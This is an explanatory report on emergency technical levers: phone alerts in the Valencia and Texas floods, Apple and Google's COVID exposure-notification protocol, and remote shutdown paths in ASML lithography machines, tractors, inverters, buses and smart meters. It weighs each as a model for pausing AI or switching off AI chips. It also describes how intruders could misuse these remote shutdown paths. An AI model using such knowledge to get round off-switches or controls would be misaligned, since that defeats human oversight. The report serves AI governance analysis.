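Officials in Valencia waited too long to send a phone alert during the floods of 29 October 2024. Spain's weather agency issued its highest warning for heavy rain at about 7:30 in the morning. The regional government's emergency committee met at 5 p.m., and phones received an alert at 8:11 p.m., more than 12 hours after the warning. By then, water had already filled streets and garages in towns south of the city. The floods killed about 230 people in the region. Testimony to the judge investigating the deaths suggests that officials discussed sending an alert, and what it should say, for well over an hour before they sent it.

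Early on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River rose about eight metres in 45 minutes, and flooding across central Texas killed at least 135 people, most of them in Kerr County. The National Weather Service had sent a flash flood warning to phones in the county at 1:14 a.m. and a more urgent one at 4:03. Kerr County could also have sent wireless alerts with instructions about where to go, but did not that night. At 4:22 a firefighter asked dispatchers to send an alert through a separate county service that reached only people who had signed up. Some subscribers received it about an hour later, and others several hours later.

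Even a prompt alert from the county would have missed some people. Mobile coverage along the river was patchy, most residents were asleep, and the girls at Camp Mystic, where 27 campers and counsellors died, were not allowed phones.

Texas and Spain also differed in who could send phone alerts. In Texas, federal forecasters could send them without asking the county. In Spain, forecasters had raised the alarm in the morning but could not send a phone alert themselves, so the message depended on the regional government. Letting a second organisation send alerts gives some protection against an official who hesitates, but it also adds another possible source of false alerts, like the one in Hawaii. That risk seems acceptable for floods, because a needless flood warning does much less harm than a missing one, but it looks harder to justify for missile attacks.

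### People who switch alerts off

RAND surveyed Americans after a national test in October 2023 and found that nearly 30 percent of Texans had turned off at least one type of alert. American phones let people choose alerts by category, so some of these Texans may have kept flood warnings on, and the figure may overstate how many would miss one. It also does not show how much opting out contributed to the deaths in Kerr County.

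Unwelcome alerts give people a reason to opt out. In October 2024, Texas police woke people across the state before dawn with an alert about a man wanted for shooting a small-town police chief in the Panhandle. Many recipients were hundreds of kilometres away, and the FCC received more than 4,500 complaints. The alert was easy for the police to send, but it made the same people harder to warn next time, a problem known as *alert fatigue*.

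Governments can restrict the right to opt out. The WARN Act let Americans block all alerts except those from the president, and in 2021 Congress made alerts from the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency unblockable too. Canada doesn't let people turn emergency alerts off. But some people have good reason to turn them off. An alarm can expose a second phone that a victim of domestic abuse keeps hidden at home, a danger that GSMA's *Saving lives through mobile-based early warning systems* raises in connection with a British test. Banning opt-outs also doesn't make people read the alerts. Sending fewer alerts, to smaller areas, reduces the annoyance that leads people to opt out.

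### What tests and templates changed

Regular tests find faults that no one would notice otherwise. In a Dutch trial between 2005 and 2007, cell broadcasts at first reached only 25 to 51 percent of participants. After researchers from Delft University of Technology dealt with technical problems and taught people about the system, the figure rose to between 72 and 88 percent. The trial does not show how much each of these changes contributed to the gain.

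Germany now holds a national test every September, and operators must remind customers once a year that the service exists. In 2021, Chile scheduled community tests for every Thursday at 11 a.m. The American national test of 17 November 2026 covered television and radio but not phones, according to CBS News' *Nationwide emergency alert test will interrupt Philadelphia TV, radio Tuesday* (2026).

Tests can cause false alerts, as happened in Hawaii during an exercise. To make mistakes less likely, the agency then required two people to send any missile alert, including a test. It also prepared a cancellation message that staff could send within seconds, so that they could correct a false alert sooner. Prepared wording might also have saved time in Valencia that evening, though it could not have made the committee meet in the morning.

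### Using a warning channel in an AI emergency

If AI agents were disrupting payments or impersonating officials, a government could use cell broadcast to tell people across the country what to do without relying on websites or social media. It would still need working masts with electricity and a way to convince people that the message was genuine.

Cell broadcast is much less suited to stopping AI development. A government that wanted developers to pause would need to contact a small number of companies and know whether each had complied. Cell broadcast provides no replies, so neither the government nor rival laboratories could use it to check that the others had stopped.

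As with cell broadcast, designers can write an emergency function into a technical standard cheaply, long before anyone needs it. That saves time later, but operators may still leave the function off until a law, a subsidy or protection from lawsuits gives them a reason to turn it on. AI companies might also worry about liability if they halted a service that hospitals or banks relied on, and a law like the WARN Act could remove that worry at little public expense.

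Hawaii's false alarm is also relevant to the OpenAI rule that staff must pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Hawaii's officials would have met that deadline easily, because they knew within two minutes that the alarm was false. They spent most of the 38 minutes correcting the mistake. A company that stops by default will sometimes stop because of a false alarm, so it needs to rehearse restarting as well as stopping.

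## Smartphones as contact-tracing devices in the COVID-19 pandemic

Contact tracing means finding people who have recently been near an infected person, so that they can isolate or get tested before they infect others. Health workers usually do it by interviewing patients, which takes time and misses people the patient can't identify, such as strangers on a bus. When COVID-19 spread faster than interviewers could trace it in early 2020, several governments turned to the Bluetooth radios that people used to connect their phones to headphones and cars. Two phones within Bluetooth range can exchange short codes, leaving a record that their owners were close to each other.

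Cell broadcast was already in the mobile standards, but nobody had prepared phones for contact tracing. Singapore launched a national Bluetooth tracing app, TraceTogether, on 20 March 2020. It worked poorly on iPhones unless the owner kept it open on the screen, because Apple restricts what other apps can do with Bluetooth in order to save battery power and prevent covert tracking.

### From announcement to release in 40 days

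The restriction was part of the iPhone's operating system, so only Apple could lift it. On 10 April, Apple (2020) announced that it would build a tracing system with Google. The two companies' operating systems, iOS and Android, run nearly all the world's smartphones. *Apple, Google bring coronavirus contact-tracing to 3 billion people* (Gurman, 2020) put the potential reach at about a third of the world's population.

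Apple and Google planned to release an interface for health authorities' apps in May and later build tracing into their operating systems, according to MacStories' *Apple and Google Partner for COVID-19 Contact Tracing*. Health organisations received a first version on 29 April, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit noted in *Google and Apple Release First Version of Contact Tracing Tools*. The public release followed on 20 May, according to *Exposure Notifications* by Wehealth, a company that made apps for the system. By then Apple and Google had renamed the system "exposure notification". It stayed off unless the phone's owner turned it on, and a later option called Express let people in some places take part without an app, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Exposure Notification System Guide*.

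Germany launched an app that used the system on 16 June. England and Wales did not launch one until 24 September, largely because the British government had first built a different kind of app.

### How the protocol works

Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) sets out the method. Every day, each phone generates a random 16-byte key and stores it, keeping 14 days' worth. From that key it computes a second key, *K*, and uses *K* to produce the codes that it broadcasts:

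identifier = AES(*K*, current time interval)

AES is a standard encryption function, and each day is divided into 144 ten-minute intervals. The phone changes its identifier about every 15 minutes, according to Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification*. So a shop that listens for Bluetooth signals can't follow a customer around town by a single code. Nearby phones store the identifiers they receive, but without the daily key nobody can tell that two identifiers came from the same phone.

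If the owner tests positive and agrees to warn others, the phone uploads its daily keys from the days when the owner may have been infectious. A server adds these keys to a list and sends it to every participating phone. Each phone uses the keys to recalculate the identifiers that the patient's phone broadcast, up to 2,016 for a patient who uploads 14 keys, and checks whether it received any of them. The server holds the keys of people who tested positive but has no record of whom they met. Someone who had collected identifiers in several places could use a published key to link one patient's movements, but only within a single day.

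When a phone finds a match, it can decrypt the transmission strength that the other phone sent with its identifier. Comparing this with the strength of the received signal gives a rough distance. The app in England and Wales warned people who had been within about two metres of a patient for 15 minutes or more, according to *Witness Statement of Simon Thompson* (2025). Thompson ran the app from June to October 2020 and wrote the statement for the public inquiry into the pandemic.

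Bluetooth was not designed to measure distance, and a body or a bag between two phones weakens the signal. Thompson reports that the British algorithm scored about 0.85 on a standard measure of accuracy, which means it would rank a risky encounter above a harmless one about 85 percent of the time.

### The centralised alternative

The first British app sent much more information to the government. According to the *NHS App Security Paper*, users who reported symptoms could send their phone's record of encounters to a central system, which estimated the infection risk of each one and alerted the people most at risk. France's StopCovid, launched in June 2020, also matched contacts on a central server. Singapore's app kept the record on the phone until its owner tested positive. The health ministry then received the record and could link its codes to phone numbers.

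A central database lets epidemiologists study where people catch the virus, adjust the risk scores as they learn more, and look for suspicious reports, which matters if people can report symptoms without a test. The drawback is that the government gets a partial map of who has met whom.

Apple's Bluetooth restriction still applied to the centralised apps. In trials on the Isle of Wight, the first British app detected about 75 percent of nearby Android phones but only 4 percent of iPhones. On 15 June, Thompson and the head of the health service's digital unit recommended switching to the Apple and Google system, and the health secretary agreed three days later. In August, members of the original team said they had fixed the technical problems, but Thompson's team carried on with the replacement.

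### Two companies set the terms

Apple and Google opened their system only to public health authorities that met the companies' criteria on privacy, security and data use, and they barred apps that used it from collecting location data. Governments had the legal authority to run a tracing programme, but the companies controlled the technology needed to make it work well, so both had some control over whether phones were used for tracing. Users could also refuse to take part by leaving the function off.

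The companies argued that people would take part only if they trusted the system. They also had to consider every government that might use it, including some that would have reasons unrelated to health for wanting a list of who meets whom. A design without a central list protected users even if a government later changed its policy.

Many health officials objected that unelected companies were making decisions about public health. France's digital minister, Cédric O, asked Apple to lift the Bluetooth restriction for StopCovid and complained publicly when it refused. Some American officials wanted location data to help human tracers find the source of an outbreak. The companies also decided which devices could take part. Thompson says they excluded iPhones older than the 6S, a 2015 model. Users of the British app asked for better compatibility with older phones.

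The companies kept their power over the apps after launch. In April 2021, they blocked an update to the app for England and Wales that would have asked people who tested positive to upload a list of the venues they had visited. The government had to release a version without that feature.

Events in Singapore supported the companies' privacy argument. The government had assured people that it would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. But in January 2021, a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under the ordinary criminal procedure code. Officials then disclosed that the police had already sought it in a murder case. By then, nearly 80 percent of residents had joined, and the government had announced plans to require TraceTogether for entry to many public places.

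This was legal, but it was still a misuse of data by authorities entitled to hold it. In February, parliament limited police access to seven categories of serious crime. Under the Apple and Google design, the health ministry would have had no such record to hand over, although police could still have seized a suspect's phone.

### Why take-up matters so much

An encounter leaves a usable record only if both people have the app. If a share *x* of the population uses it and people meet at random, each person in an encounter has the app with probability *x*, so it can detect at most about *x*² of contacts. With 30 percent use, that limit is 9 percent. Doubling use to 60 percent quadruples the limit to 36 percent.

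If 30 percent of the population uses a contact-tracing app and people meet at random, the app can detect 9 percent of contacts. Not all users who test positive warn others, and if half do, the share falls to 4.5 percent. But app users often live or work with other app users. If half of the people they meet also have the app, it can detect 15 percent of contacts before any loss from non-reporting.

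Thompson's team found that take-up abroad ranged from 3 percent in Italy to 24 percent in Australia, and set a target of 40 percent. To give people more reasons to install the app, the team added local risk levels, a symptom checker, test booking and a way to check in at pubs and other venues by scanning a poster. Six million people downloaded the app on the first day. By 13 October, the total was 17.5 million, about 36 percent of adults, though fewer people kept using it.

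With the check-in feature, the designers had in effect created an everyday function after the emergency began. It became much more useful in spring 2021, when some venues had to collect visitors' details. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) report in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* that the number of active users rose from about 13.5 million in December 2020 to 18 million in early July 2021.

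That summer, so many people received alerts that newspapers called it a "pingdemic". Users could switch off contact tracing, as they could phone warnings, and from late June to late September the number of phones with it on fell by about a quarter, from 13.9 million to 10.6 million. Kendall and colleagues suggest that the alerts and the bad publicity may have caused the drop.

### How many infections the British app prevented

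Researchers had to estimate what would have happened without the app because no government randomly assigned it to some towns and not others. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) did this in two ways for the last three months of 2020. Kendall and colleagues adapted one of the methods to cover the app's first year.

| Period and method | Cases averted | Deaths averted |
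|---|---|---|
| October to December 2020, model | 284,000 (108,000–450,000) | 4,200 (1,600–6,600) |
| October to December 2020, comparison of areas | 594,000 (317,000–914,000) | 8,700 (4,700–13,500) |
| September 2020 to September 2021, model | 1 million (450,000–1.4 million) | 9,600 (4,600–13,000) |

For comparison, England and Wales recorded about 1.9 million cases and 32,500 deaths in those last three months of 2020.

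The model starts with the alerts, about 1.7 million of which the app sent in the first period. Six percent of the people alerted later reported a positive test, similar to the 6.9 percent for close contacts whom human tracers found, so the alerts were about as well targeted as manual tracing. That 6 percent amounts to only about 100,000 people known to be infected. The estimate of cases averted is nearly three times as large because each prevented infection also prevents the ones that would have followed from it, so an app that misses most contacts can still have a substantial effect.

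The other method compared neighbouring local authorities with different levels of app use. More people used the app in richer and more rural areas, which might have had fewer cases anyway. Even before the app launched, case numbers were different in places where many people later installed it. Wymant and colleagues therefore compared only neighbours with similar case numbers before the launch, which removed the correlation between app use and earlier case numbers. They acknowledge that other differences may remain. For example, people in areas with high app use may have found it easier to work from home during the November lockdown.

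An unplanned experiment supports the finding that the app worked. On 29 October 2020, an update lowered the threshold for sending an alert. Alerts per infected user rose by a factor of 2.9, and the estimated effect of the app rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. An unrelated difference between areas is unlikely to have grown by about the same factor at the same time.

The size of the effect is less certain. Kendall and colleagues estimated it for each day by multiplying the number of alerts by the share of recipients who were infected, the share of their infectious period in which only the app had warned them, the reduction in their risky contacts, and the number of later infections that would have followed. They had little data on whether people obeyed the alerts, so they assumed that recipients cut risky contacts by 60 percent before the Delta variant spread in May 2021 and by 40 percent afterwards.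 The published ranges appear to come mostly from varying those two figures, so the true uncertainty is wider.

Some errors probably make the estimates too low. Many infected people never reported a test through the app, and the model leaves out benefits such as faster test booking. Other assumptions could make the estimates too high. The estimate of deaths assumes that app users and the people they might have infected had the same risk of dying as the general population. The model also assumes that the government would have imposed the same restrictions without the app, but a faster rise in cases might have led to an earlier lockdown. Independent replication is also desirable because Tsallis, who worked on both studies, was employed by Zühlke, the company that built the app.

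Protecting users' privacy made the app harder to evaluate. The statistician Michelle Kendall, a co-author of both studies, wrote in *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* (2021) that the app's design had left the team with "very little data to work with". The researchers had to make assumptions about some things that a central database would have shown.

The app was cheap. Thompson reports that it cost £12 million from July to October 2020 and was forecast to cost £11 million over the following five months. The greater burden fell on the people who received 7 million alerts in the first year, most of whom were probably not infected. Many had to stay at home, and some lost wages. Alerts do little good if recipients can't afford to isolate, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) found that people asked to isolate had too little financial and practical support,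 according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*.

### Apps that few people used

The British results do not apply to countries where people ignored the app. People downloaded France's StopCovid app about 1.9 million times in its first three weeks, but only 68 users reported a positive test and the app alerted 14 people. France kept the centralised design and relaunched the app as TousAntiCovid in October 2020. Downloads later reached tens of millions, partly because people could use the app to store the vaccination certificate they needed to enter restaurants.

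Many Australians registered for their government's app, COVIDSafe, but it identified only 17 close contacts whom human tracers had missed, according to the health minister who closed it in 2022. Australia had few infections for much of the time the app was in use, so the app had less to find, but it also had technical problems on iPhones.

Canada used the Apple and Google system, and people downloaded its app nearly 7 million times. The country recorded almost 4 million cases before the government closed the app in June 2022, but only about 57,000 users entered a positive test. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* (Sun, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) used a model much like the British one, in which the estimated benefit depends on the number of alerts. So few people reported a positive test that the benefit could not be large, however good the protocol was.

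In the United States, each state decided whether to take part. Dozens considered building an app, but it was harder than they had expected and only a handful did, according to Android Central's *Google shutters the COVID-19 exposure notification feature on Android*. The Express option later let states take part without building an app.

### Does the capability still exist?

Governments wound down these systems as the emergency receded. Singapore wound down TraceTogether in February 2023, and the British app closed that April. American states turned off alerts on iPhones after the federal public health emergency ended in May, according to Engadget's *Most states halt use of Google and Apple's COVID-19 exposure notification system*. 9to5Mac reported that Apple had added a way for health authorities to do this, with a message informing users that their phone was no longer logging nearby devices.

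The companies then ended the service for everyone. The interface has been unavailable since 18 September 2023, according to Google's *Exposure Notifications API service update*. Wehealth, whose app depended on it, told users, "We had no choice or say in this matter." It said it was still working on a replacement that would not need the companies' special support.

Phones still have Bluetooth, and the protocol is public, so Apple and Google could probably restore their exposure notification system faster than they built it. But health authorities would again need apps, a way to confirm positive tests, staff who know how to run the service, and millions of people to turn it on. The system now exists mostly as a published design, and rebuilding it would depend on the same two companies.

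### Cooperation between rivals

Apple and Google are rivals, but they agreed on a common system and released it within weeks. A few cloud providers and chip companies likewise control much of the world's AI compute, so they might be able to act together quickly in an AI emergency. Governments could then find, as France did, that private companies decide which measures are technically possible. Settling in advance who has the final say would help.

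Agreeing to pause AI development would be harder, however, because developers would give up far more than Apple and Google did for exposure notification. Exposure notification also relied on honesty, because infected users could withhold their test results. Still, its method of matching contacts shows that people can learn one useful fact about each other without revealing everything else. AI developers would similarly need to confirm that a training run had stopped without handing over the model, but they would also need protection against a rival that lied.

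## Maintenance and billing connections that can also switch machines off

Apple could turn down France's request about Bluetooth because it still controlled the software on phones it had already sold. Makers of tractors, buses and factory equipment often keep similar control over their products. They install a connection for an ordinary purpose, such as sending updates, and whoever runs the connection can often stop the machine too.

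### How a service connection becomes an off-switch

In many modern machines, software controls whether the motor turns or the current flows. The manufacturer adds a modem or an internet link, and the machine installs any new software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. A company that can replace the software can install a version that prevents the machine from starting, even if nobody designed an off-switch. An update can also disable machines by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

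Other connections come with a stop command. Theft protection locks a stolen machine, and some billing systems cut off customers who haven't paid. A diagnostic connection is less dangerous if it only sends readings out, but manufacturers often send updates over the same link.

A supplier can also stop a machine without a connection to it, by withholding spare parts, engineers and updates. The machine then runs until something breaks. This is much slower than a remote shutdown, but the owner can't prevent it by disconnecting the machine.

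### ASML's machines in Taiwan

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips. Its biggest EUV customer is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures most of the world's leading AI chips. Each machine is about the size of a bus and costs more than €200 million.

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported, citing only anonymous sources, that ASML and TSMC could both disable TSMC's chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to the Bangkok Post's version of the story, two sources said that American officials had privately raised concerns about an invasion. Two others said that ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines remotely. The sources described the shut-off as part of the machines' regular servicing and updates.

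ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. ASML also declined to comment to the technology site TNW, and TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) called it uncertain whether the company had this power. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had come closest to confirming it publicly when he told CNN that an invasion would leave the factory "non-operable". But he said this was because the factory depends on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, parts and software, an explanation that does not require a remote switch.

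There is no public information on whether ASML would send a stop command or a disabling update, whether the shutdown would damage the machine, whether a skilled engineer on site could reverse it, or who would have to approve it. Some customers, including TSMC, do part of the routine maintenance themselves and have access to the machines' systems, so TSMC's staff could perhaps disable the machines by hand.

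The most important unknown is whether the machines keep running when they lose contact with ASML. An invasion would probably cut Taiwan's undersea cables, and an occupying army could disconnect the machines anyway. If the machines keep running, the remote switch works only if somebody uses it before the connection is lost. If they stop, an ordinary cable fault could halt much of the world's production of advanced chips, so TSMC would have good reason to refuse to buy such machines.

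The report may have been useful to the governments involved whether or not it was accurate, because China has less to gain from seizing the factories if it expects them to be disabled.

### Withholding parts and service

The slower method of shutdown, withholding spare parts, is better documented. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines soon stop working without parts from ASML. ASML made a related argument publicly in June 2026, after the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that one of the machines might have reached China. The company said it had never shipped one there, as Shah, Dey and Peverieri reported in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*. It added that a 180-tonne machine that needs constant servicing could hardly be moved or operated without its knowledge, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). ASML had an obvious interest in saying so, but no evidence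 for Lutnick's suspicion has become public.

It is harder to say how long a factory would last without service. China has many of ASML's older lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* suggested that some of them might stop working by 2025 without maintenance and parts. That forecast was never properly tested, because the servicing continued, and in 2026 American lawmakers were still trying to end it.

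The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would have American officials press allied governments to require licences for servicing equipment at listed Chinese plants, and then to refuse those licences. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, if the allies did not comply within 150 days, the United States would impose the controls itself, on the grounds that the machines rely on American technology. TrendForce (2026) reported that a House committee approved the bill in April, but that it had not become law by 22 July. ASML is technically able to withhold service, but the Dutch government can forbid it to provide any, and the U.S. government can pressure both.

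In *New Momentum, Old Problems*, the Washington think tank CSIS expects that an abrupt end to servicing would reduce output at China's two main memory-chip makers and raise prices for American companies too.

Threatening a cut-off also encourages the customer to find another supplier. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype had not yet produced working chips, but if China can eventually make and maintain its own machines, ASML's refusal to service the machines it has sold there will matter much less.

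### Is the pause button already built?

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international ban on creating superintelligent AI, sees ASML's switch as a way to stop AI development. Its *Building the Pause Button* cites the remote kill switches and concludes that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built". It also calls for further measures, including controls on chips that companies already own.

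An emergency response would have to rely mainly on those further measures. Lithography machines make chips but aren't needed to run them, so data centres could keep training AI models even if every EUV machine stopped. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s were operating at the end of 2025. It also estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years, so most of these would keep working for years.

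A rough calculation shows what a halt in production would do. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Suppose that sales had always grown at this rate, that every chip lasts exactly four years, and that production then stops completely. If the world's compute at that moment is 100:

| Years after the halt | Compute still running | Compute if production had continued |
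|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 96 | 250 |
| 2 | 86 | 625 |
| 3 | 62 | 1,563 |

The middle column falls slowly because most of the chips are new. In this example, chips sold in the previous two years provide 86 percent of the compute. That is consistent with Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, where shipments from the last two years make up a large majority of the total. The halt would therefore greatly limit future growth but have almost no effect on what developers could run next week.

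Developers would also learn to do more with the chips they had. In *The Closing Window*, MIRI researcher Barnett (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, 86 units of compute after two years would do the work of 774 at the start. Progress might slow without new chips to experiment on, but it would not stop. Barnett also points out that a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can then run on just a few. Halting chip production would therefore not help against a dangerous model that already existed.

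Using ASML's switch to pause AI would also disrupt the supply of processors for phones and laptops, which are made with the same machines. It wouldn't reach Chinese factories that make AI chips on older equipment, though PauseAI notes that these produce many defective chips. The United States and its allies would be reluctant to shut down their own supply while China's continued.

A production halt makes more sense as part of a lasting agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers a ban on making new AI chips as a fallback if countries cannot prevent smuggling. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) judges a halt feasible because there are so few suppliers. For example, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors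 could check satellite images and a factory's electricity use to confirm that it had closed.

A government can order a factory on its own territory to close, so none of this requires a remote switch. ASML's switch would matter mainly if whoever held the factory refused to close it. Stopping chips that are already running takes other means, such as cutting off their electricity or using off-switches built into them.

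### Tractors stolen from a Ukrainian dealer

The best-known case of a wartime remote shutdown involved farm machinery. In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, CNN reported. Some went to Chechnya, more than 1,100 kilometres away. The dealership's staff tracked the machines by GPS, and when the thieves tried to use them, they found them locked remotely.

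CNN relied on an unnamed local contact, and the published accounts do not make clear whether the dealer or the manufacturer sent the command. The contact also said the thieves were looking for a way around the lock and could sell the machines for parts. That August, a security researcher known as Sick Codes demonstrated full control of a Deere tractor's display after working on its circuit board. A software lock can therefore delay thieves, but it protects a machine much less once somebody has it in a workshop.

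The everyday function here was theft protection, and it worked as designed. Farmers elsewhere have worried about the same control in peacetime. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Deere, alleging that it illegally forces farmers to use its authorised dealers for many repairs by giving only those dealers the full repair software. If a tractor won't run until an authorised technician visits, the farmer loses the use of it at harvest time just as if someone had locked it remotely.

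### Radios in solar inverters

A solar inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current the grid uses. Manufacturers connect inverters to the internet for monitoring and updates, and owners usually put them behind a firewall that blocks unwanted traffic.

Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made inverters and batteries. A hidden radio could let someone bypass the firewall. The two sources were anonymous, named no manufacturers, and did not say how many devices the experts had examined. An undocumented radio could also be left over from a design that the factory sells in several countries. The finding showed a possible route for an attack but no evidence that one had occurred.

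Inverters had already been shut down remotely through an ordinary connection, without a hidden radio. In November 2024, someone in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere during a dispute between the manufacturer Deye and the American supplier Sol-Ark over who could sell them. Households lost the use of equipment they had paid for because someone with rightful access to the connection misused it.

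The industry association SolarPower Europe estimates that Chinese-made inverters serve more than 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity. The continental European grid keeps reserves to cover a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts. On a sunny day, switching off 1.5 percent of that solar capacity at once could use up the entire reserve.

Lithuania responded with a law, in force since May 2025, that bars Chinese suppliers from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations larger than 100 kilowatts. Existing installations had another year to comply. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed broader powers to restrict equipment from high-risk suppliers in 18 critical sectors, including energy.

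Lithuania's rule deals well with connections that owners know about, like the one in the Deye dispute, but it can't do much about an undocumented radio. Replacing the equipment would deal with both but would cost far more, and buyers chose Chinese inverters largely because they were cheap.

### Buses in a Norwegian mine

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area, tested two of its buses in a disused mine, where the rock blocked outside signals, so that its experts could study each bus's communications in isolation. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

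Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Yutong could update the software and had access to the systems that control the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but could not drive it remotely. The VDL bus could not receive updates in this way. Yutong said it used the data only for maintenance and improvement, and stored data from European vehicles in Germany.

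Nobody demonstrated a remote shutdown. Ruter inferred the danger from what the update system could reach, which was reasonable because waiting for proof could have meant a shutdown while buses were in service. The comparison between the two buses is less informative than it looks because one was three years older, and newer European buses may have remote updates too.

Ruter could have removed the SIM card but would have lost useful services. It decided instead to set stricter security requirements for new buses and to develop a way to delay incoming signals, so that staff can inspect an update before it reaches the vehicle. This keeps those services and gives Ruter, as well as the sender, control over whether an update goes through. However, the delay also holds up urgent security fixes, and inspection helps only if staff can recognise a harmful update.

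### An off-switch in every home

Smart electricity meters differ from the machines above because utilities openly wanted the off-switch. When Britain was planning to replace 47 million gas and electricity meters, the Cambridge security researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper (2010), warned that the nation's enemies might be able to turn off the lights. It was announcing a paper by two of the university's computer scientists, Anderson and Fuloria (2010), *Who controls the off switch?*

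The everyday function was collecting unpaid bills. European suppliers generally couldn't cut off customers who owed money, but they could move them to prepayment. This often meant getting a court order and sending staff to replace the meter, sometimes at physical risk. A smart meter let the supplier make the change by sending it a message. In Italy, where the utility Enel had installed more than 30 million smart meters, remote switching had already produced large savings.

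Utilities gained from being able to switch off meters remotely, but most of the harm from an attack would fall on everyone else. Anderson and Fuloria imagined an intruder taking over the central control system, ordering every meter to cut the supply, and then changing the meters' cryptographic keys so that the utility could not turn them back on. Electricians would have to reconnect homes by hand, some people would die, and replacing the meters would take years. The intruder could cut off customers this way without attacking the power stations, which are hard targets.

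One tempting solution is to give every household an emergency "on" button. The trouble is that people could use it to get electricity without paying, which would defeat the purpose of the switch. Anderson and Fuloria proposed several safeguards that would keep the billing function:

| Safeguard | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | The meter warns the customer and waits about 14 days before moving to prepayment | Power cuts during a shortage can't wait 14 days |
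| Shared control | Taking over a meter requires two companies, or a company and the regulator | More parties have to cooperate in a crisis |
| Rate limit | The regulator's equipment approves only a few thousand takeovers a day | Large legitimate changes are slow too |
| Backup key | A second key, kept offline, overrides a stolen one | Someone must guard it and decide when to use it |
| Local reserve | A button releases about 20 kilowatt-hours | It lasts only a few days |

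They also suggested using temporary price rises instead of compulsory disconnection during shortages, which would remove one reason for having a mass off-switch. For customers who had agreed to such a tariff, a supplier could raise the price from, say, 15p to 150p per kilowatt-hour for two hours. Households with batteries would switch to them, and anyone who badly needed grid power could still buy it.

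### What regulators required

Britain kept the switch but adopted protections similar to some of these. Messages to and from the meters pass through the Data Communications Company, which the government licensed in 2013. A meter will carry out a command that could cut off the supply only if the energy supplier has signed it and the communications company has checked it and added its own authentication. An intruder who stole only the supplier's key could not disconnect anyone. The company also holds back messages when a supplier sends more than a preset number, which should stop a sudden order to disconnect a million homes from going through.

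These protections are aimed at intruders, but a supplier using the switch as intended can also do harm. The energy regulator, Ofgem, tightened the rules on forced prepayment after a 2023 scandal over British Gas agents breaking into vulnerable customers' homes to fit prepayment meters. Since November 2023, suppliers have had to make a welfare visit and at least ten attempts to contact a customer before imposing prepayment, even if they do it remotely. They cannot impose it at all on some households, such as those where everyone is over 75 and has no support. The visits add back part of the expense that remote switching was meant to avoid.

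The Netherlands went further and left the disconnection switch out of later generations of its smart meters. Intruders therefore can't use those meters to cut off power, but Dutch utilities gave up the savings on unpaid bills that the switch would have brought.

Rate limits suit electricity meters because nobody has a good reason to disconnect every home at once. The rightful holder of an off-switch for AI, however, might need to stop thousands of machines within minutes, and a rate limit would delay that order as well as an intruder's. Such a switch would have to rely more on requiring several people or organisations to approve the order, and on a backup key for restarting the machines if an intruder got through.

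## Wiretapping functions in telephone networks and their capture by intruders

Telephone networks have a function that lets police listen to a customer's calls, which engineers call *lawful interception*. Telephone companies don't benefit from it the way utilities benefit from a smart meter's off-switch, and they install it mostly because the law requires them to. Police use it routinely, so it isn't strictly an emergency function, but it does nothing on a customer's line until somebody activates it. Intruders have taken control of it in at least two well-documented cases.

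### How a lawful wiretap works

Phone calls pass through a switch, a large computer that connects one line to another. In most countries, police who want to tap a phone get a court order and take it to the phone company. The switch then copies the customer's calls and sends the copies to a line that the police use.

*The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) explains how wiretapping works on telephone switches made by Ericsson. Software in the switch copies the calls, and phone company staff enter each court order in a separate management program. Both programs keep a list of taps. If a number is on the switch's list but has no matching order in the management program, somebody has probably tapped it illegally.

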